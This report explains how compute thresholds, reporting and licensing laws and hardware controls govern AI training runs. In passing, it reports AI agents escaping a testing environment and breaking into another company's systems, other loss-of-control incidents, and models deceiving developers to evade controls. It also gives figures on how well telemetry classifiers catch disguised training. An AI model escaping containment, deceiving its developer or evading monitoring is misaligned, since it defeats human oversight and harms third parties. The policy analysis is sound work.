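# Technical limits on AI training and legal duties to report or obtain a licence

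## Two ways to govern a training run: legal duties and built-in limits

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which engineers arrange in a structure called an architecture. During the run, a computer feeds the model data, usually text or images, one portion at a time. After each portion, the computer adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model does better on the next. At the end, the developer has a file of parameters to run, sell or publish.

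Governments can govern the largest training runs in two ways. They can pass a law that requires the developer to notify an authority or obtain a licence, for example, or they can arrange for the chips, and the cloud services that rent them out, to measure a run or stop it at a set size. Legislatures have so far relied on legal duties. Built-in controls are mostly proposals, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that the ones international agreements would need most are also the least mature. If built-in controls became reliable, a legislature might reasonably question whether it still needed the legal duties.

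### Chips, clusters and rented computers

Large training runs use AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for computer graphics. Developers wire thousands of these chips together into a cluster inside a data centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, reports that Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and that xAI had the first cluster of 100,000 H100s by July 2024. Runs for the most advanced models usually last two to four months.

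A few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, own computers on this scale, but most other developers rent them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that three cloud firms, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated the rental market outside China. Renting matters to regulators because it often puts a third party between the developer and the hardware, and that party keeps billing records and can cut off access.

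The same survey sets out the usual case for regulating AI through compute, or computing power. A large cluster is detectable because it fills a building and draws megawatts of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed. Data and algorithms are less detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Once somebody publishes an algorithm, for example, anyone can copy it freely and nobody can recall the copies. Only a handful of firms can make the most advanced chips, which also makes compute easier to regulate.

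Detectability is limited because a satellite picture may show a data centre, but not which model is inside or whether the machines are training AI at all. A regulator needs the owner's records to find that out, which raises privacy concerns.

Regulators count the operations used in training because the count is statistically related to the risks they worry about. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the size of its prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler (2024) acknowledge in *Training Compute Thresholds* that each link is loose and that compute is therefore "a very crude proxy for risk". They still favour using it as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before the run begins and an outsider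 can check it without seeing the model.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed over a whole training run. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. People often confuse training compute with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. The law article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that an older Nvidia chip, the A100, running at 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

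For language models there is a short formula, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that developers split their text into. The six comes from two steps that the computer repeats for every token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 2N operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. Together, the two passes take about 6N operations per token.

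Training a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens of text takes C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. This is nine times a threshold of 10^25 and just below one of 10^26. Both thresholds have appeared in legal instruments, so the same run could carry heavy duties under one and none under the other.

Erben and colleagues tested the estimate on Llama 3.1 405B. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The short formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, so it is less accurate when developers train mainly on very long documents. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N has to count only those active parameters. If only a tenth of the trillion parameters in the example were active, the total would drop to 9 × 10^24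 FLOP, below both thresholds.

Another way to count a run's operations is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, and Erben and colleagues put the achieved share for language models at 20% to 60%. At 40%, 100,000 H100s would finish the example run in about 26 days, while 16,384 would need more than five months.

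In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts either method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the true figure for a run estimated at 9 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 1.17 × 10^26. That whole range is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the estimate alone would not show whether the run exceeded a threshold of 10^26.

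The two methods also rely on different information. The developer knows N and D. The cloud provider, or a meter in the chip, can record how long and how hard the hardware ran, but that record alone doesn't show which operations went into which part of the work. If a legal definition counts only some of those operations, an accurate hardware total may still differ from the legal total.

The European Commission changed the formula's conditions slightly when it copied the formula into a regulatory document. The 2020 paper left out the text-length term because its models' internal width was much larger than one twelfth of the length of the text they read at once. The Commission's version of this condition uses the number of parameters instead of the width. Any current language model easily meets that condition because it has billions of parameters. The error seems to matter little in practice,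 given the 6% above, but it shows that a technical rule of thumb can pick up mistakes when regulators adopt it.

### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, among other things. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Under either instrument, a developer could carry out a training run of any size as long as it met the duties that applied.

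A compute cap is an amount of computation that nobody may exceed. It can be set by law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals for a higher threshold beyond which all development would have to stop, with narrow exceptions such as a multinational safety consortium. A cap can also be built into hardware, and Ansari discusses a proposal for chips that count their own operations and halt at a set total. A licensing duty falls somewhere between a threshold and a cap. The duty begins at a threshold, but if the authority refuses a licence, the threshold becomes a cap for that developer, although a person made that decision and presumably had to give reasons.

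Setting a cap too low has more serious consequences than setting a reporting threshold too low, because it prevents some harmless models from being built rather than just adding paperwork. Heim and Koessler argue from similar considerations that the cruder a proxy is, the less burdensome and less final the requirement attached to it should be. By that principle, a hard cap on compute seems a poor choice, since it attaches the most final consequence available to a measure they call very crude. A defender of caps could reply that no better measure exists in advance for runs far beyond anything yet attempted, and that a crude limit is better than none. That reply has some force for very high caps but much less for low ones.

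### Laws and walls

The idea that a machine can regulate people owes much to the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. In *The Law of the Horse* (1999), an article about the internet, Lessig named four things that constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture. Law and social norms both constrain through the threat of punishment, but with norms a community does the punishing. Markets constrain through price. Architecture is the physical world as people find it or have made it and, online, the software and hardware.

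All four already affect training runs. Some developers have to notify an authority. Other researchers think badly of a company that publishes no safety tests. Training is also expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million. The speed of the chips and of the cables between them limits what anyone can train in a month.

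Architecture constrains people immediately, whereas a person can break a legal rule and answer for it later. As Lessig put it in a footnote, "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on." Even when the law requires a developer to obtain a licence beforehand, a company can start its run without one, then face the penalty or argue in court that the law never applied to it. If the chips stop at a technical cap, any argument about whether they should have stopped comes after the run has been interrupted.

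Built-in limits are not perfectly secure in practice, because chips have faults and determined actors may find ways to evade technical controls. Ansari argues that because absolute protection is out of reach, governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces. But those traces are useful only if somebody inspects them and somebody else is held responsible for what they show, so a legal duty is still needed.

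Lessig also pointed out that law can work through the other three. A government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax it, pay for advertisements against it, or order manufacturers to reduce the nicotine in cigarettes. A statute requiring a meter in every AI chip would work like the nicotine order. So the choice is usually between a law addressed to the developer and a law addressed to whoever makes the chip or runs the cloud, rather than between law and technology. Either way, someone chooses the threshold. "People choose how the code does these things," Lessig wrote in a later magazine essay, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), where he worried that the public would have no part in choosing.

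### Rules and standards

The older legal distinction between rules and standards matters here. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) begins its economic analysis with their costs. Rules usually cost more to create because the legislator has to work out the content in advance. Standards cost more to use because people must guess what they require and a court must decide later. In *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow described the difference as one of timing, since a rule gets its detail when the authority issues it and a standard gets its detail when someone applies it to what a person has already done. One of his concerns was that rules, being precise in advance, can catch conduct they should leave alone and miss conduct they should catch.

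A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a rule, while a duty to take adequate measures against systemic risk is a standard. A chip can apply even a very intricate rule if someone has specified all of its content beforehand, but it cannot determine afterwards what was adequate in the circumstances. A legal duty that is not already a rule must therefore be turned into one before hardware can apply it.

The numerical thresholds are also partly standards, because applying them takes judgement. When the European Commission explained which operations count towards 10^25, it declined to give a complete list because training methods change too fast. Instead, it said that developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. A developer's lawyers can work with that principle and ask the regulator if in doubt, but an engineer programming a counter must decide every such question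 before the chip leaves the factory, or at least before the run begins.

### Three things "replace" could mean

People who ask whether technical controls can replace legal duties may have quite different things in mind.

Replacing a legal duty with a technical control may mean repealing the duty. The control would then have to achieve everything the duty did, and how hard that is depends on the duty. If a law only prohibited training runs above a certain size, a technical cap that worked would make it largely unnecessary. The revoked American order required much more, including the results of red-teaming (tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave) and an account of how the company protected its parameters from theft. A count of the operations used in training doesn't provide that information.

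They may mean deemed compliance, in which the duty stays in the statute and a developer that uses an approved control counts as having fulfilled it. EU law already has a similar arrangement that doesn't rely on hardware. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, a provider can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice that has passed an official assessment, or by other adequate means. If a technical control replaced the code, somebody would have to approve the device, and the legislature would have to specify who is in breach when an approved device miscounts.

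Or they may mean only that a technical control should check the developer's reports, which would hardly replace the duty to report. Ansari found that the EU, American and British arrangements all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of confirming them. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that those records could be used to calculate the total number of operations performed. A measurement error in such a check would lead to a letter and further questions from the regulator, whereas the same error in a technical cap could end the run.

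The answer may well depend on which sense and which duty are in question. A billing record accurate to within 30% could be good enough to test a developer's claim that it stayed below 10^25 FLOP when the bill indicates 9 × 10^25, but it would be a poor reason to repeal the duty to report.

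## Reporting and licensing duties: what the law requires and what it obtains

Legal duties on AI developers differ mainly in what an authority can do once the developer has complied. Most duties give the authority information, in some cases early enough for it to act, but only a licensing duty gives it a veto.

### What each kind of duty gives an authority

A notification duty requires the developer to tell the authority once that something has happened or soon will. The EU's AI Act gives a provider two weeks from when its model passes 10^25 FLOP or when the provider learns that it will. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP that takes 26 days passes 10^25 on the third day. If the two weeks began only then, the notice could arrive on the seventeenth day, with about two-thirds of the run complete. The Act's preamble assumes that providers know earlier because they have to set chips aside in advance, so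 the notice should normally come before the run or near its start, but the provider doesn't have to wait for an answer.

Periodic reports are due even when a developer releases nothing, so the authority can learn about models that the company uses only internally. If reports are quarterly, though, the authority may not learn about an event on the first day of a quarter until three months later.

An incident-reporting duty applies when something goes wrong. It gives the authority facts about real failures, which no training plan contains, and perhaps a chance to stop the harm from spreading. How useful the duty is depends largely on how the law defines an incident.

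Registration puts a developer, a model or a cluster on an official list, so the authority knows whom to ask. The authority usually can't refuse a complete application for registration. Under a licensing duty, it can refuse an application, and the developer may not start until the authority has agreed.

A developer that needs a licence has to wait for the authority's approval, even after sending in complete papers, whereas one that only has to notify, report or register can go ahead without a reply. By that test, the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois do not require a licence for training.

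China requires something close to a licence before release. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a company to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion, and in practice the regulator can withhold registration. Training a model does not trigger this duty, however large the training run.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 51 of the AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them, but the provider can contest this. With the notice it must send under Article 52, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold unless the European Parliament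 or the member states object.

Once a model is classified, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks found, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

These duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Act did not let the Commission fine providers until 2 August 2026. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. This last power is close to a veto over sales in the EU, but it applies only after the provider has trained the model, and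 usually after the model's release.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the American law that other states have copied. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 binds only developers. SB 1047 would also have bound cloud providers and auditors, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS.

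The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, classifies developers by training compute and revenue. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or has begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

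Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report by the day it releases a new model, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must summarise the results of those assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

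Under its two thresholds, SB 53 can require more of a start-up than of a far richer company. A start-up with little revenue that trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations must produce the short report and the incident reports, but not a framework. A far richer company whose largest model took 9 × 10^25 operations has no duties under SB 53, although the same model would be subject to the full set of EU duties.

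A developer must report a critical safety incident to the OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to its parameters count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk that a single event will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

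SB 53 does not require developers to announce a training run. A developer could begin one, finish it and use the model internally for weeks before the OES received anything. The developer also doesn't have to report how much compute it used, so the state never receives the figure it would need to check who meets the law's threshold. Legislators seem to have noticed this problem, since they told California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

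The department can only recommend changes to the law. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts this for California because the state's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the law itself. It argues that Congress is far slower, so a federal copy of SB 53 would need an agency with the power to change which models and incidents the law covers. The European Commission already has some power of this kind.

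SB 53 also includes a deemed-compliance clause. The OES may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal rule then counts as complying with the state's. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53 and can face a state penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

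New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, that also requires independent evaluation. Legislators in California and New York removed a similar requirement from their own bills before the governors signed them, according to CSIS.

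All three laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up and disclosure holds developers to their own safety commitments. SB 53's preamble acknowledges that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. For them, the statute mostly adds a penalty for departing from those frameworks, and some uniformity.

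South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold set by an implementing decree, to identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a training run of that size would cost about $70 million, so the fine is too small to deter a developer. Companies may still comply to stay on good terms with the ministry.

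### The federal duty that lapsed

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute. Its reporting duty covered both current and planned training runs. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the order through quarterly reports. Developers would have reported the runs they planned for the following six months and answered the department's questions within 30 days. The department expected the rule to cover no more than about 15 companies. Since the largest runs usually last two to four months, officials would in most cases have heard of a run well before it began. SB 53 does not require such advance notice. The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order about four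 months later.

Federal arrangements since then have been voluntary, with one exception. CSIS reports that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which companies may give the government access to models before release, and that five developers have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body. The exception is an export control directive of 12 June 2026, which blocked access by non-U.S. citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive applied to use of the finished models and did not restrict training.

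### Bills that would go further

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Since then, the more demanding American bills have tended to fail, while laws that mirror what companies already do have passed. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published model legislation in 2024 that would have required developers to get a permit before training the most capable systems. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would instead forbid developers to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they were complying with a federal testing programme.

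Outright bans differ from reporting and licensing duties because they leave the authority nothing to decide case by case. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California lawmakers have proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

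A federal law could also remove state duties. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), nobody has formally introduced the draft yet, and it could conflict with some of California's current proposals.

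California's proposals are the most ambitious. In November 2026, Governor Newsom's administration published recommendations that the state set the baseline safety standards that companies now set for themselves. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists wider incident reporting, power to order a shutdown in an emergency, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

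Two bills followed on 7 December. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the texts of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) describes it as SB 53 with evaluators inside the companies, actual enforcement and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. Developers would have to assess severe threats before using a model internally, as well as before releasing it. The OES could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, but developers would still not need permission to begin training.

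### SB 27, a compute cap that relies on company reports

The other bill, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making better AI, with no technical control to enforce the limit. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it, and its sponsors are the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project.

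Much of what follows comes from *Analyzing SB 27*, an assessment by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, so they mostly criticise it for being too weak.

The cap would apply to a developer that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous 12 months, counting both compute and staff pay, and had trained at least one model using more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said it would reach the five fastest-moving labs but did not name them. From 1 April 2027, these developers could use no more than a fixed percentage of their compute for frontier research and development, which includes training runs, experiments and the AI agents that help with the research.

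The bill would also impose a waiting period after a developer last changed a model's parameters. During that period, the developer could keep training and testing the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work, but could not use it to automate its own AI research. The drafters have left both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

A limit on the share of a company's computing used for research, unlike a limit on the size of a training run, rises as the company adds chips. Suppose the bill capped that share at 40%. A company with a million H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, performs about 10^27 operations a month and could use 4 × 10^26 of them for research. If it doubled its chips to serve more customers, its research allowance would double too. The bill's cap sets no ceiling on the size of a training run, so a company with enough paying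 customers could lawfully train a very large model. The cap does limit how close a company can come to devoting its whole fleet to building the next model, which is the situation that people who worry about recursive self-improvement fear most.

The cap also depends on what the computing is for. An AI agent that writes code for a company's billing system presumably falls outside frontier research, but the same agent on the same chips falls inside it when it writes code for a training run. Safety research is harder to classify, because finding out why a model misbehaves may also show how to make it more capable. The total number of operations doesn't show which work counts as frontier research, but the company's records might, if it keeps them honestly and the law defines the term.

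SB 27 measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose how to count them. Lifland and colleagues object that developers could exploit that freedom to report a smaller research share. They also think it is unfair, because companies with a wide mix of chips would have more choice than others.

Checks on compliance would rely on monthly public reports from the companies, covering how they divide their compute, what their models can do and how much employees say in surveys that AI speeds up their work. The bill would not require independent verification of these reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap began, although Newsweek describes them as subject to it. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit, and the cap on five of the industry's richest companies would depend on figures they reported themselves.

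A company that broke the rules would face a court order and a fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of its global annual revenue, whichever was greater, for each violation and each day. That percentage is blank too. Only the attorney general could bring a case, and there are no criminal penalties. A company that spends $10 billion a year on research spends about $27 million a day, so a daily fine of $1 million would add less than 4% to that spending. Whether the cap deters a company of that size will depend almost entirely on the percentage the legislature chooses.

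Lifland and colleagues have two larger worries. The first is that the cap and the waiting period exempt models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. As methods improve, models below that line may become good enough to do much of the research the bill is meant to slow, so they recommend removing or revising the exemption. The second is that the bill comes too late. The cap would start in April 2027, and one author's median forecast for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers is May 2027. The others expect it later that year. They hope the bill would provide "quite optimistically, a year or so" of extra time. Even the April date looks hard to meet. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. An ordinary California statute takes effect the following January, so an April start would presumably need the two-thirds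 vote that the state requires for urgent legislation.

The opposite worry is that the state will set the limits badly. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 and now thinks that risk is worth taking, but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon likes AB 1 but has doubts about a cap on a fraction of compute. According to Focal News, the OES would review both limits every quarter, and from July 2027 it could slow AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. A small emergency-management agency would thus be steering the research budgets of the leading AI companies, and I expect the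 fight over the bill to be as much about that as about the percentage.

### What the duties have produced so far

SB 53 has been in force for almost a year and is the best available test of what a reporting duty obtains. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) interpret the law's purpose as gathering evidence. They argue that acting too early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed, so legislators should first use the law to find out what the risks are. The law relies on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, and on public bodies to verify what they disclose.

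The public can see little of that evidence. The California Office of Emergency Services (OES) has opened a portal for confidential incident reports and risk summaries, linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 exempts these submissions from the state's public records law. The office's first report to the legislature on the incidents it has reviewed is due on 1 January 2027, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. Until then, nobody outside the government can say how many incidents companies have reported, if any. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had compelled developers to report safety test results under the federal order, but it never published those results.

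The documents that companies must publish have been more useful to outsiders. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had committed itself to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This remains an allegation, but the group could make it without access to OpenAI's computers, by comparing a published promise with what the company had published since. This kind of check is weaker when a company promises less, which is one reason for the governor's proposal that the state write the baseline standards.

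The first serious test of the duty to report incidents came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That is unsurprising given the statute's wording. The definitions based on harm don't cover an intrusion that injures nobody and costs far less than a billion dollars, and the clause on deception covers only models that deceive their own developer. So hundreds of agents could escape a developer's control and attack another company without the developer having any duty to tell the state.

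This failure came from a definition, which legislators can change. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or models had reached outside networks. If it filed reports on any of them, the confidentiality rule would prevent the public from knowing that it had.

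Enforcement has come by other routes. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the suit alleges a lack of safeguards led to the hack. The suit concerns how the company secured and monitored its tests rather than a failure to report. In December Bonta described the office's work on SB 53 itself as monitoring compliance.

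Nobody has yet had to prove a compute figure in public. The newer American laws rely on developers' own numbers, as did the arrangements that Ansari examined. The EU at least receives a notice that it can question. Under SB 53, a developer might in good faith estimate a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations at 9 × 10^25, an error well within the 30% that the European Commission tolerates. It would then conclude that the law did not apply to that model and file nothing, so the OES would have no document to question.

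## How technical controls measure, restrict or stop computation

In that case, a figure from someone other than the developer would have given the OES something to question. Cloud companies already hold such figures. Engineers have also proposed chips that would count their own operations, report the total and stop at a limit.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-level mechanisms of this kind, of which seven monitor what chips do, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules, and rated how ready each one is. A "currently deployable" mechanism has a functional prototype or a production system. A "near-term" one needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The ratings are Ansari's own judgements, based on published work rather than new tests.

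Eight of the 20 controls can be deployed now in at least one version, though none of the eight puts a limit inside a chip. They are cloud records, workload classification, power monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, suspension of cloud accounts, export controls and legal duties to report compute.

| Mechanism | What it senses | Who controls it | What it can block | Ansari's rating |
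|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records and customer checks | Chip-hours rented; the customer's identity | Cloud provider | The customer's account | Records deployable now; checks near-term |
| Workload classification | Power, memory and network use | Data-centre operator or auditor | Nothing by itself | Deployable now with cooperative operators |
| On-chip metering | Operations performed | Chip maker | Nothing by itself | Requires R&D |
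| Signed usage allowances | How much allowance is left | Holder of the signing key | The chip | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip | Holder of the licensing keys | The chip, or certain kinds of work | Requires R&D |
| Networking limits | Which chips are connected | Chip maker or licensing authority | Large clusters | Speculative on the chip; near-term outside it |
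| Location checks | Signal travel time | Whoever runs the reference servers | Nothing by itself | Near-term in software |
| Remote shutdown | Whether a licence is valid | Holder of the signing key | The chip | Requires R&D; politically speculative |

### Cloud records and customer checks

A cloud provider can learn a good deal about a customer's work without looking at the work itself. It has data on the chip-hours it bills for, the network between the chips, the power they drew and the bandwidth they used.

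Chip-hours convert easily into operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP and a warning were set at half of it, the provider would contact a customer using these chips at about 35 million chip-hours, without seeing any code or data.

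But the total doesn't show what the chips were doing. A company that rented 100,000 H100s for 29 days to train a model would get much the same bill as one that rented them to answer users' questions.

In a customer check, the cloud provider verifies who the customer is, who owns and runs the company, and what the computing is for, much as a bank does before opening an account. The revoked American order required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when foreigners used their services to train large models. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the provider can suspend the account or allocate fewer chips. This is the only form of remote shutdown already in routine use.

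Providers' checks on customers don't cover companies that train in their own data centres, as some of the largest do. Customers can also evade the checks if each provider makes them alone, so Ansari rates customer checks as near-term even though any one provider could introduce them easily.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules meant to stop companies that cannot lawfully import certain chips from renting them in data centres in third countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at an American server company complained that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. The rules target export violations and do not limit the size of a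 training run.

Electricity metering is a cruder check that also covers privately owned data centres. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, at up to 700 watts each, can draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. An operator could not easily hide that demand from a power company, but a climate simulation on the same machines might look similar. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misidentify other work as training.

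### Recognising training from its traces

AI training is easier to recognise when a computer program combines several measurements. This kind of program, called a classifier, learns from labelled examples which patterns of power, memory and network use go with AI training. According to Ansari, classifiers trained on records from an MIT supercomputer have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. The operators were cooperative and had no reason to disguise their work.

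Even when operators cooperate, a classifier that is 95% accurate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of the training runs and 495 of the other jobs, so about five in six flags would be wrong. A regulator could tolerate that if a flag led only to a phone call, but if a flag stopped the job, the classifier would interrupt far more other jobs than training runs.

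*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses only nine readings from Nvidia's data-centre chips, such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The chips already provide these readings, and collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip or expose the customer's code, data or model. An earlier system relied on a detailed debugging tool that added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours.

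Rahman and Tajdari also tested their classifier on 20 families of attempts to hide training, each time excluding the tested family from the data used to train the classifier. It averaged 98.2% accuracy, but detected only 42.6% of the training in the hardest attempt. The lower figure matters more for detecting training by a determined developer, who would look for the method that hides training best.

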